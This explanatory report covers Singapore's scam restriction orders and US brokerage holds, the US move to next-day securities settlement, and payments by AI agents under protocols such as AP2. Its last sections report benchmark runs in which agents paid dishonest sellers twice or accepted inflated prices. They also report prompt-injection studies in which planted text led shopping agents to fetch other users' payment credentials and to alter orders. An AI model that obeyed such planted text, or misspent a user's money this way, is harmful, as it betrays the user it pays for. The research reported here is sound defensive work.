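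An order goes by default to Singapore's seven major retail banks, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). The police can include another bank if they suspect the victim will use an account there. The order blocks online and counter transfers, cash machines, credit cards and loans. It lasts for up to 30 days, but the police can cancel it early or extend it five times, by up to 30 days each time.

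The victim can ask the police to release a fixed sum for daily expenses, which she collects at a bank branch. If she needs more, she has to show evidence such as a rent demand or a medical bill. Members of Parliament had suggested giving victims immediate access to some money without an application, but Sun replied that scammers might exploit any channel that let victims reach their accounts.

Automatic bill payments stop too. The ministry had wanted to exempt them, but the banks said this would require significant changes to their systems. In March 2026, the government decided not to prioritize those changes, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Shanmugam, 2026). Someone under an order may therefore have to ask the police for money to pay an electricity bill that their bank used to pay automatically.

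By February 15, 2026, the police had issued 12 orders. They had lifted one because they no longer considered the person at risk, two had run for the maximum period, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for living expenses, and the police had approved it for all ten.

The number of orders reached 18 by June 30, an average of 1.5 a month, while Sun had expected five to ten a month. The police may usually succeed in persuading victims, or they may seldom find the most stubborn ones before the money is gone. When Parliament debated the bill, the police were not tracking how often they succeeded, so the number of orders alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

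### Two people who would not believe the police

The first person to receive an order was a 75-year-old woman who thought she was helping Elon Musk save his business. Her daughters told the story to reporters, and most of the details are in AsiaOne's *Elon Musk 'needed' her to save his business* and Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026).

She met the supposed Musk on TikTok, and they moved to WhatsApp. On video calls, the scammers used AI to imitate him. The calls and messages came in the middle of the night, so her family knew nothing about them. Over about three years she sent the scammers S$600,000, the life savings she shared with her 83-year-old husband.

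She kept the payments small to avoid attracting attention. AsiaOne reported payments of S$1,000 to S$2,000 each, while Mothership reported a range up to S$5,000. Even at S$5,000 each, she would have needed 120 transfers. Singapore's 24-hour hold on rapid withdrawals began later, but payments like these would have been too small to trigger it.

In April 2025, she tried to send S$67,000 in one payment. Standard Chartered flagged it, and the police contacted her daughters. She told them that Musk had introduced her to Donald Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, and that she was helping to manage their finances. She would not show the family her messages, and she rejected everything they and the police told her.

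The Act was not yet in force. The police issued the order on July 10, nine days after the Act took effect, and extended it five times, until January 5, 2026. With her accounts blocked, the woman contacted an estate agent about selling the couple's home. When her husband of 50 years refused to let her sell it, she told him she wanted a divorce.

The order did not change her mind, and in March 2026 her daughters said she was still talking to the man she believed was Musk. But late in 2025, doctors had diagnosed her with psychosis, and the daughters activated a lasting power of attorney, which lets them manage her finances. The six months gave the family time to arrange protection that would outlast the order. Without it, she could have started paying again on January 6. Her husband had his heart surgery that month.

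Her illness makes her an unusual case. The man with the trading app, whom AsiaOne calls Charlie, may be closer to an ordinary investment scam victim. He had put in S$8,000, most of his savings, on the advice of a "trading mentor" he had never met. He trusted her partly because she had sent him money to invest, which the police said came from other victims. The app showed a profit of S$80,000.

The police issued his order in November 2025, after two weeks of calls and visits. He changed his mind in January, when he tried to withdraw his profits and couldn't. A single 30-day order would have expired before he did so.

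Charlie's experience suggests that instead of repeating the warning during a hold, bank staff would do better to ask the customer to withdraw most of her money from the investment before adding more. A small withdrawal proves little, because some scammers pay out small sums to build trust. But a scammer is unlikely to return S$50,000 to get another S$10,000. He will probably invent a tax or fee that she has to pay first, which gives the staff something specific to warn her about.

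### Money that leaves without a transfer

Scammers can avoid transfer holds by having victims hand over valuables in person. Singapore's police describe victims giving cash and gold to couriers, and buying luxury watches for them. Some victims of fake investments hand over large amounts of cash, believing they are investing it. In email scams aimed at companies, employees buy gift cards in shops and send the scammer the codes, thinking they are helping their boss.

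Other victims give a courier their bank card and tell the scammer the PIN. The courier can then withdraw cash. The bank sees a genuine card and a correct PIN, and it has no transfer to hold.

A restriction order covers more of these cases than an ordinary hold does, because it also blocks cash machines, withdrawals and credit cards. It can't stop a victim from handing over gold she already owns. It doesn't cover accounts with cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance companies or e-wallets, although the police can stop her from funding them from her bank. It also doesn't block the account of a relative who agrees to pay for her. The 75-year-old woman tried to send money from her family's accounts and planned to cancel her insurance policies for cash.

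People outside the banks therefore have to notice the fraud. Singapore's police work with gold and watch dealers to help staff recognize victims. But a jeweler has no power to make an elderly customer wait, may find it awkward to question her about a large purchase, and loses the sale if she walks out.

### Longer holds at American brokerages

In the United States, brokerages can hold an older customer's money without first involving the police. FINRA's Rule 2165 covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the brokerage reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment. If the brokerage reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting such a customer, it may hold a withdrawal or a securities trade.

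The initial hold can last 15 to 25 business days. The brokerage can add another 30 if it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court and still believes exploitation is taking place. The hold can therefore last up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks, though a state agency can ask for longer.

FINRA proposed in January 2026 to raise the limit to 145 business days. The brokerage could add three periods of 30 days if it kept asking the authority about the case, had no answer and still had grounds for its belief. FINRA also proposed a new Rule 2166, which would allow a short delay, or "speed bump", for customers of any age. The first version allowed up to five business days, but the version FINRA sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August allows up to ten (FINRA, 2026). The SEC has to approve both changes.

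| | Who decides | Who is covered | What stops | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's restriction order | Police | Scam victims of any age | All outgoing payments, withdrawals and borrowing, except what the police allow | 180 days |
| Rule 2165 today | Brokerage | Customers 65 or over, or with an impairment | Suspicious withdrawals and trades | 55 business days (11 weeks) |
| Rule 2165 as proposed | Brokerage | The same | The same | 145 business days (29 weeks) |
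| Rule 2166 as proposed | Brokerage | Customers 18 or over | Suspicious withdrawals and trades | 10 business days (2 weeks) |

The proposed hold for older Americans could last slightly longer than Singapore's, but it blocks less. A brokerage that restricts a whole account must have a way to allow legitimate payments, such as regular bills. It loses the rule's legal protection if it stops payments it has no reason to suspect.

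FINRA wants the longer limit because investigations are slow. In a 2020 survey, about 53% of brokerages said they had been unable to resolve a withdrawal case within 25 business days. FINRA calculates that about 28% of firms had cases that took more than 50. These are percentages of firms, not cases, so a brokerage with one slow case in a hundred counts the same as one where most cases are slow. FINRA acknowledges that firms resolve most cases within the current 55 days.

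A longer hold may not solve the problem. In America, local adult protective services agencies investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, and their association told FINRA that financial exploitation cases can take more than a year. If an agency hasn't replied after 11 weeks because it has too few staff, it may not reply after 29 weeks either, and the customer can't make the withdrawal in the meantime.

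The short delay in Rule 2166 instead gives the brokerage two weeks to talk to a customer away from the scammer and explain the suspected fraud. After that the customer decides, unless a court or regulator steps in. This will help people who can be persuaded, but it would not have helped the woman who believed in Musk.

Extending delays to younger customers makes sense if American scam victims resemble Singapore's. In the first half of 2026, people aged 65 and over made up only 14.4% of scam victims in Singapore. They lost more on average than other age groups, S$42,347 each, but their losses were only about 29% of the total lost by victims whose age was known.

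Brokerages also have to ask most customers to name a trusted contact, whom the firm can call if it suspects exploitation. The contact gets no power over the account. In a 2024 survey, 42% of investors said they had named one. Among those who had not, 81% did not remember being asked, and about half were willing to name one. A phone call to a son or daughter may expose a fraud long before an agency replies, so brokerages could probably help a good deal just by asking more often.

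### Whether anyone should overrule the customer

The first argument against these powers is that the money belongs to the customer. An adult may lend her savings to an unreliable brother, put them into a friend's failing restaurant or give them to a preacher without anyone's permission, even if her family is appalled. If she has heard the warnings and still wants to pay, it is hard to see why a police officer's opinion should count for more than hers.

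The officer may also be wrong, and the person has few ways to show it. Suppose a widow really does have a partner abroad, whom she met online and who needs money for an operation. She will keep talking to him, keep believing him and want to send more, which are the signs the police look for in a victim. Insisting firmly that he is real makes her seem more deceived. She can offer proof, but a private person in another country may have little that would satisfy an investigator.

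Her appeal goes to the Commissioner of Police, who can decide it on documents alone and whose decision is final. The order remains in force while she waits. The police therefore decide both whether to block her accounts and whether to uphold the block on appeal.

For up to six months, she must ask the police for access to her own money and justify anything beyond a basic allowance. Her husband may have to do the same if they share an account, though nobody thinks he has been deceived. Sun conceded that this was "not ideal." The ministry had wanted to exempt joint accounts that need every holder's approval for a payment, but the banks said this would be difficult to operate.

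Eugene Tan, a law professor in Singapore, said the law might be another sign of the "nanny state." Jamus Lim, an opposition member of Parliament, called the bill a significant intrusion into private transactions but supported it. Another member, Hazel Poa, proposed letting people opt out, arguing that they have a right to decide how to use their money.

Another worry is that American brokerages may profit from holding a customer's money. A brokerage that charges 1% a year would earn about $1,100 on a $200,000 withdrawal that it held for 29 weeks. The risk of losing an angry customer gives the firm a reason to be careful, but she can't move the disputed money until the hold ends. The American Securities Association, an industry group, supports short delays but has warned that long ones could lock older people out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association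 urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026). NASAA (2026), the state securities regulators' association, supports FINRA's plan but wants clear oversight and guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief.

The best reply is that a deceived person hasn't chosen what is about to happen. Suppose a man outside a restaurant hands his car keys to a stranger he mistakes for the parking attendant. A waiter who takes the keys back is not overruling him, because the man never meant to give his car to a thief. The woman in Singapore wanted to help Elon Musk, but her payments did nothing for him. She differs from a gambler or a generous sister, who knows where the money is going.

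The scams also harm people other than the victim. The S$600,000 included savings that the woman's husband needed for his operation, and Charlie's account received money stolen from other people. Unlike Britain, Singapore has no general right to a refund for people who authorized the payment, so a victim there may have no protection left once the money has gone.

An opt-out that took effect immediately would defeat the law, because scammers would tell their victims to use it. Poa's idea would work better with a long delay. If an opt-out took six months to take effect, a scammer would have to keep his victim convinced for as long as an order can last, while people who object on principle could opt out years before anyone tried to deceive them. Some of those people would later lose their savings to scams. The government instead limited how long orders can last. Sun told Parliament that anyone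 who still insists on paying after the last extension bears the responsibility.

The argument about deception doesn't easily justify that limit, because if the woman still believes in Musk on day 181, her consent is no better than it was on day one. A time limit makes more sense as a safeguard against police mistakes, and because people who have failed to persuade her for six months are unlikely to succeed with more time.

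Mistakes matter more as the police gain other powers. Parliament passed a law on September 9, 2026, that lets them restrict, for up to three years, the banking and phone services of people involved in scams, Lianhe Zaobao reports. Members worried during the debate that innocent people could lose access to their accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). Officers could disagree about whether someone like Charlie, who unknowingly received stolen money, is a victim or a money mule.

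The police have good reason to block a suspected victim's payments while they check whether the recipient is genuine, but much less reason to keep blocking them for six months on their own judgment. Singapore could let the police act immediately, as they do now, and have a judge review each order within a few days. The police issued only 18 orders in the first year, so the reviews would take up very little of the courts' time.

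## The move to next-day settlement of securities

Buyers and sellers on American stock exchanges agree on a price in a fraction of a second but exchange the shares and money on a later day. This exchange, called settlement, happened two business days after the trade (T+2) until May 28, 2024, when the United States shortened the wait to one business day (T+1).

The delay between a securities trade and its settlement existed mainly to give firms time to process the trade, not to prevent fraud. As their technology improved, the delay fell from five business days to three in 1995 and to two in 2017. It may catch an occasional fraud, since a thief who sells shares from a hijacked account may be unable to withdraw the proceeds until the sale settles. But it also creates the risk that either side will go bankrupt before it pays or delivers. Regulators shortened the delay largely to reduce that risk.

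### From trade to settlement

Suppose a fund manager buys 50,000 shares at $40 on a Monday, for a total of $2 million, on behalf of two funds. Several things have to happen before the trade settles:

1. In allocation, the manager tells the broker how to divide the shares, such as 30,000 for one fund and 20,000 for the other.
2. The broker sends back a confirmation of the details. The manager, or the custodian bank that holds the funds' assets, checks it and affirms that it is correct.
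3. The clearing house nets the brokers' exchange trades, so a broker that bought a million shares of a company and sold 950,000 receives only 50,000.
4. The funds make sure that $2 million is available in the right account.
5. The depository, which keeps the electronic record of who holds the shares, delivers them in exchange for the money.

In the United States, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) owns both the main clearing house for shares, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), and the depository, DTC. According to DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers*, netting removed 98.65% of the amounts due in April 2026, leaving about $1.35 to pay for every $100 of trades. Individual investors rarely notice these steps, because their brokers already know which account each order belongs to.

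### What the wait costs

NSCC guarantees the trades it clears. If a broker fails before settlement, NSCC has to complete the broker's trades and absorb any loss from a change in price. It therefore makes each broker deposit money in a clearing fund, and requires more when the broker has more unsettled trades or prices become more volatile.

Suppose a broker's customers buy $100 million more in shares than they sell each day. At the end of each day, the broker has $200 million of unsettled purchases under T+2 and $100 million under T+1. If the broker fails and the shares fall by 10%, NSCC loses $20 million on them under T+2 and $10 million under T+1.

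These deposits disrupted trading in January 2021, when small investors rushed to buy GameStop, a struggling video game retailer, through apps such as Robinhood. NSCC required Robinhood to pay $1 billion or face possible liquidation, according to Mondaq's *Will the GameStop Frenzy Change the Equity Markets*. Accounts of the amount differ, partly because NSCC lowered its demand during the morning. Robinhood could not use its customers' money for the deposit, so it stopped them from buying GameStop and several other shares, though they could still sell. SEC staff concluded, in a report quoted in The TRADE, that some brokers restricted trading in reaction to NSCC's margin calls and capital charges.

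A customer's GameStop purchase increased the deposit Robinhood owed NSCC until the trade settled, even if the customer had paid in full. Next-day settlement would have reduced the number of unsettled purchases, but NSCC would still have asked for a larger deposit because the share price was so volatile.

### The American change and its results

The SEC adopted next-day settlement (T+1) in February 2023. All the commissioners favored a shorter cycle in principle, but Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented over the timetable, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments Shortening the Settlement Cycle*. The change covers shares, corporate and municipal bonds, and some funds. Peru switched on the same day as the United States, and Canada, Mexico, Argentina and Jamaica switched a day earlier.

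The SEC also adopted a rule to speed up affirmation. Brokers must either sign written agreements with the other firms that process a trade or adopt written procedures, as Morrison Foerster's *New SEC Rules and Amendments Shorten the Standard Securities Transaction Settlement Cycle* explains. Either way, the aim is to complete allocation, confirmation and affirmation by the end of the trade date. DTC's cutoff for affirmation is 9 p.m. Eastern time.

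The table combines announcements from DTCC with DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024) and its latest published rates.

| | Before T+1 | July 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date | 73% (January 2024) | Nearly 95% | 94.80% |
| Failed deliveries, trades netted by NSCC | 2.01% (May 2024) | 2.12% | 2.14% |
| Failed deliveries, other trades at DTC | 3.24% (May 2024) | 3.31% | 3.01% |

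Affirmation rates improved most among custodians and investment managers that affirm trades themselves. They met the 9 p.m. cutoff for 51% of trades in January 2024 and 88% in July. Managers that used automatic matching went from 92% to 96%. Much of the overall improvement seems to have come before the switch, since DTCC publishes a "pre-T+1" rate of 88.39%, compared with 73% in January.

Failed deliveries barely changed. Both failure rates are now slightly higher than DTCC's other pre-T+1 baseline, which was 2.00% for netted trades and 2.83% for the rest, but the rate for non-netted trades is lower than the May 2024 average. DTCC led the campaign for T+1 with two trade associations, so it had an interest in showing success. Still, neither baseline suggests that the shorter deadline caused a large increase in failures.

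The clearing fund fell 23%, from an average of $12.8 billion in the three months before the change to $9.8 billion afterward. If brokers pay 5% a year to raise this money, the reduction saves them about $150 million a year. Some of the fall may be due to calmer markets. The fund shrank by less than half even though the settlement time halved, presumably because the deposits also have to cover price changes while NSCC sells a failed broker's shares.

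### One mismatched trade under both systems

Next-day settlement (T+1) gave firms less time to correct mistakes. Under two-day settlement (T+2), firms had until 11:30 a.m. the next day to affirm a trade, and they met that deadline for about 90% of trades, according to A-Team Insight's *New DTCC Report Recommends Best Practices to Achieve T+1 Settlement Success*. US share trading closes at 4 p.m., so they had 19 and a half hours after the close. DTCC's *T+1 Affirmation Report* puts the time for handling problems under T+1 at about five hours.

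The difference is larger for investors in Asia. Suppose the manager who bought the 50,000 shares works in Singapore, which is 12 hours ahead of New York in summer. Before going home on Monday, he leaves the order with a New York broker, who carries it out at 2 p.m. New York time. The broker's confirmation has the right price and number of shares but lists an old custodian account for the smaller fund.

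The manager also needs US dollars. He would normally exchange his Singapore dollars through CLS, a settlement system that completes both sides of a currency trade at the same time, so that neither party pays and gets nothing in return. CLS must receive the trade details by 6 p.m. New York time on the day before settlement.

| New York time | Singapore time | Under T+2 | Under T+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
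| Monday, 2 p.m. | Tuesday, 2 a.m. | The broker buys the shares | The broker buys the shares |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | Tuesday, 6 a.m. | No deadline | CLS cutoff |
| Monday, 7 p.m. | Tuesday, 7 a.m. | No deadline | Recommended deadline for allocation |
| Monday, 9 p.m. | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The manager's staff arrive and find the wrong account | Affirmation cutoff, just as the staff arrive |
| Tuesday, 11:30 a.m. | Tuesday, 11:30 p.m. | Affirmation cutoff | Past the deadline |
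| Tuesday, during the day | Tuesday night | Not yet due | The trade settles or fails |
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | Wednesday, 6 a.m. | CLS cutoff | Already due |
| Wednesday, during the day | Wednesday night | The trade settles or fails | Already due |

Under T+2, the staff have a full working day to email the broker, correct the account and buy dollars. Under T+1, both main cutoffs have passed by the time they start work. The trade can still settle on Tuesday, but someone has to correct and enter the delivery by hand. If nobody does so in time, the delivery fails and the smaller fund receives its shares late.

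The manager could avoid this by employing people overnight or letting a custodian in New York affirm his trades. He could also keep US dollars ready, which ties up money, or buy them on Tuesday morning outside CLS. If he buys them outside CLS, he might pay his Singapore dollars to a bank that fails before delivering the US dollars. So for some foreign investors, T+1 replaces part of the risk in the share trade with a risk in the currency trade.

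Before the move to next-day settlement, the industry considered asking CLS for a later cutoff but found that CLS could not introduce one in time. According to DTCC, CLS reported in July 2024 that its volumes were in line with historical trends. This suggests that most firms coped, although problems among Asian fund managers could easily go unnoticed in a total for all currency trading.

### Fixing the details and undoing the trade

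The extra day under T+2 helped firms correct their records of a trade that both sides accepted, but it did not let either side back out. If the manager had ordered 50,000 shares when he meant 5,000, the records would have matched and the funds would have owned 50,000 shares.

Separate rules deal with trades at obviously wrong prices. For off-exchange trades in listed shares, FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* generally gives an official 30 minutes to act after learning of the trade, or until trading starts the next day in extraordinary circumstances. An evening trade in a $60 share normally counts as clearly erroneous if its price is at least 6% away from the last sale. The rule does not cover a trade made at the market price, even if the buyer mistakenly bought ten times too many shares.

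During regular hours, American exchanges now rely mostly on price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent price. According to the Texas Stock Exchange's notice *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), trades within the bands stand, with limited exceptions.

These deadlines are short because other people act on a trade immediately. Suppose a woman buys shares at a mistakenly low price and resells them a minute later. If the exchange cancels only her purchase, she has sold shares she doesn't own and may have to buy replacements at a higher price. The longer officials wait, the more of these later trades they have to undo.

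In July 2025, a technical fault led Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges to cancel all trades made after 5:00:08 p.m., according to Markets Media's *Nasdaq Nordic Cancels Equity, ETP & Equity Derivatives Trades* (2025). However, the exchange could not cancel the affected derivatives trades that day because the clearing house had reached its cutoff for end-of-day processing, according to The TRADE's *Nasdaq Nordic and Baltic trading back up and running after technical glitch*.

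Settlement does limit cancellation in one unusual case. FINRA can cancel several days of trades if they all relied on the same seriously wrong information about a share issue, but not trades that have reached their settlement date. Suppose such an error affects trading on Monday and Tuesday, and FINRA discovers it on Tuesday evening. It could have cancelled both days' trades under T+2, but under T+1 Monday's trades have already reached their settlement date and must stand.

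### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for quantity instead of the box for value. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index worth about $7,700 each. FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to it:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
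| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after blocks that the trader could not override | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

A missing price feed helped hide the mistake. The system used a price of minus one, so the figure the trader checked was minus 58 million, which looked right for a $58 million sale. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that a trader was allowed to override and clicked "OK" on a final screen that showed the total as about $196 billion.

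The order went in at 8:56 a.m. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large ones. At 9:07, the trader noticed an unexpected position in another system, and by 9:10 had found the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order. By then, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4%. At its worst, the crash reduced the market's value by €300 billion, according to Fortune (2022).

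The completed sales were not due to settle for another two days, but the delay did not help Citigroup. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, saw no reason to cancel the trades made during the crash, according to Wall Street on Parade's *Citigroup’s Role in “Flash Crash” in Europe Yesterday*. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold.

A delay before the sales did help. The algorithm was supposed to spread the order over the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled. Other controls suspended many of the orders while they were running.

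But a hard limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the mistake from reaching the market. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and the London desk added one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the error. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large British banks and investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also criticized how easily traders could click through the warnings, and recorded that the regulator had repeatedly raised concerns about the firm's trading controls.

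### Europe's turn, and settlement on the same day

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland plan to move to T+1 together on October 11, 2027. T+2 remains standard until then, and a notice to exchange members published by Cision (2026) applies it to trades made on June 1, 2026. The move is harder for Europe than for the United States because European trades pass through many depositories and clearing houses, in several currencies.

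A common settlement cycle would remove one cost of the present mismatch. If a European fund sells French shares on Monday to buy American ones, it has to pay for the American shares on Tuesday but does not receive the money for the French shares until Wednesday, so it must borrow for a day or keep spare cash. After October 2027, both payments would happen on the same day.

DTCC argues against moving the whole American market to same-day settlement, or T+0. It says firms would have to redesign much of their processing and would find currency deadlines even harder to meet. Most respondents to a consultation by the EU's securities regulator also thought the costs would largely outweigh the benefits. Many of these firms would have to pay for the new systems, so they had a reason to object, but the Singapore example shows that the currency problem is real. DTCC accepts that some firms may want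 same-day settlement for part of their business. India began testing an optional version with 25 shares in March 2024.

Tokenized securities could make settlement even faster. A token is a digital record of ownership on a shared ledger. Software can exchange it for digital money in a single step, so neither side has to trust the other to complete the trade. In December 2025, SEC staff cleared the way for DTC to run a three-year trial of tokenized versions of some of the securities it holds. However, a market could also use tokens while keeping T+1.

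Instant settlement would nearly eliminate the risk that a counterparty fails between trade and settlement, but it would also remove the benefit of netting. If a broker's customers buy $100 million of shares during a day and sell $99 million, the broker pays only $1 million at settlement with netting. If each trade settled immediately and the purchases came first, the broker would need $100 million before any money from the sales arrived.

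## How AI agents pay for their users, and which payments can be undone

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as choosing a pair of shoes and paying for them. The user may not see the product or the price until afterward. If the agent makes a mistake, her chance of getting the money back depends largely on how it paid. She has months to dispute a credit card charge, but nobody can reverse a payment in digital currency once the network has confirmed it.

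Few people let agents pay unsupervised at the end of 2026, but payment companies are building systems for it, mostly by adapting cards. These systems are designed mainly to prove what the user allowed. It is much less clear who pays under them when the agent makes a mistake.

### One purchase under Google's protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. More than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords.

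AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has allowed. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. If anyone alters a mandate after signing, the signature no longer matches.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of limited-edition sneakers by an agent whose user has left:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits but contain no final order. One allows a single pair of gold sneakers, women's size 9, from one named shop. The other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop.
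2. A screen run by ordinary software, not by the AI model, shows the user both mandates. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Her approval expires after an hour.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199. The shop signs an offer that lists the item, the price and a 30-day return policy.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this exact purchase with its own key. In the sample, it signs the payment 13 seconds after the user's approval.
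5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against her limits. It then issues a token, a substitute for her card number that works only for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the goods against her limits, and its payment processor checks the token and takes the payment.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The agent decides very little here, because the user has chosen the shoe, the size and the shop. She could give it more freedom by listing several acceptable products and shops, or by allowing repeat purchases up to a total budget. But the shop's software can only check limits expressed as data. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but whether the seats are "close" is a matter of judgment. A shop that is unsure what the user wants can require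 her to come back and approve the order herself.

Each company sees only part of the record. The shop receives the checkout mandate. The credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network receive the payment mandate, which names the shop, the amount and the card. The user's bank may also receive a signal that an agent placed the order. Nobody could tell from the payment mandate alone that the agent had bought the wrong size. A code that appears in both mandates links them in a dispute.

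The user can sign the open mandates with her own digital credential, or the agent's provider can sign them after she approves. If the provider signs, the shop and the bank have to trust it that she approved. Its signature is weaker evidence than hers in a dispute, because the provider might be at fault.

### Few live purchases

AP2 is still mostly a specification. Its sample agents use mock payment services, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe purchases that users truly delegate to agents as something for "the near future."

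Visa counted hundreds of purchases by agents in December 2025 and predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to buy things by the 2026 holidays, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. By July 2026, agents were making live purchases in Europe from merchants such as lastminute.com, with cards from more than 30 issuers. Each payment was tied to the user's specific instruction and to a passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device, as The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe* reports. In November, Visa extended its preparation program to merchants and payment processors, with more than 140 participants, though much of the program is still testing.

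Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay, which gives agents tokens instead of card numbers. Its chief executive, Michael Miebach, told investors in the autumn of 2026 that the market was in its "early days" and that volumes were rising every week but were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Canada had its first Agent Pay purchase in September, as a pilot, according to the announcement carried in RTTNews' *Mastercard, Flybits, Rogers Test Agentic Commerce Safeguards In Canada* (2026). The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a November announcement devoted to an agent's purchase of one cup of coffee. None of these announcements gives a total number of purchases, but Visa's "millions" still seem far off.

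The best-known consumer service, OpenAI's Instant Checkout, has closed. It launched in ChatGPT in September 2025, using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe. ChatGPT recommended products, and the user confirmed the details and paid without leaving the chat. Only about a dozen of Shopify's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools by March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*. Walmart offered about 200,000 products, but shoppers were roughly a third as likely to buy them in the chat as on Walmart's own site, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026). A Walmart executive quoted in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* said customers feared that buying items one at a time would bring them five separate boxes.

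OpenAI moved purchases to merchants' own apps and checkouts. In November 2026, it was still directing its business tools toward product discovery, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). Payments through ChatGPT may well grow again, because the Agentic Commerce Protocol continues and OpenAI's new agreement with Mastercard also covers Agent Pay.

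Distrust is one likely reason for the slow start. In a Visa survey released in September 2026, 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them.

### Mistakes without an attacker

The results of a shopping test that Visa published in November 2026 partly support the doubters. In the test, 22 models from 12 AI companies each attempted 15 tasks, such as choosing a television, three times. The model had to ask about requirements the simulated customer left unsaid, and to buy nothing if no product was suitable. The models failed 42.8% of the runs overall. The best model passed 82.2% of its runs and the worst passed 28.9%.

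About 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, because a model also failed if it bought without learning enough to justify its choice. Models passed all three attempts at the same task only 34.2% of the time. Visa sells services for agent payments and benefits from concern about their reliability. The test also stops before checkout, so it measures how well models choose products but doesn't cover how they handle money.

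*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 current models on 80 tasks each. In each task, the model had to buy data within a small budget from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The payments were real but tiny, often a tenth of a cent.

The models failed 175 of the 960 runs, and 119 runs (12.4%) contained a payment or budget error. They completed 93.8% of the tasks that centered on staying within a budget, but did much worse with dishonest sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. When a seller quoted more than its listed price, the agent accepted in 60 of 343 cases.

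Results varied widely between models. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks with no payment errors, while GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, agreed to every one.

In one of those nine cases, Sonnet paid the dishonest seller another $0.001, while Opus refused and bought the same document elsewhere for $0.010. Sonnet fell for the trick but spent less, which shows that an error count doesn't measure money lost. Refusing is still the better habit when the second charge is $200.

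Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which develops the benchmark and runs the gateway they used to access the models. Each model attempted each task only once, and even the best models, which made no payment errors in 80 tasks, could have a true error rate of up to about 4%. At that rate, an agent that made 50 purchases a year would get about two wrong. Ordinary software could catch many of these errors by comparing each charge with earlier receipts and the seller's price list.

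### Sellers and strangers who steer the agent

In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, such as a product page or review, and the text makes the agent follow that person's instructions instead of its user's. The user sees nothing unusual because she never reads the page.

Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on AP2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planted text changed the agent's ranking of products in every attempt. In a separate attack, the attacker typed instructions directly to the agent, which revealed data from another person's account in 20% of cases.

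Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested the small Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

| Effect of the planted text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent fetches another user's payment credentials | 90% |
| The agent assembles a valid order that differs from what the user saw | 56% |
| The agent switches from the cheaper item on display to a more expensive one | 73.3% |

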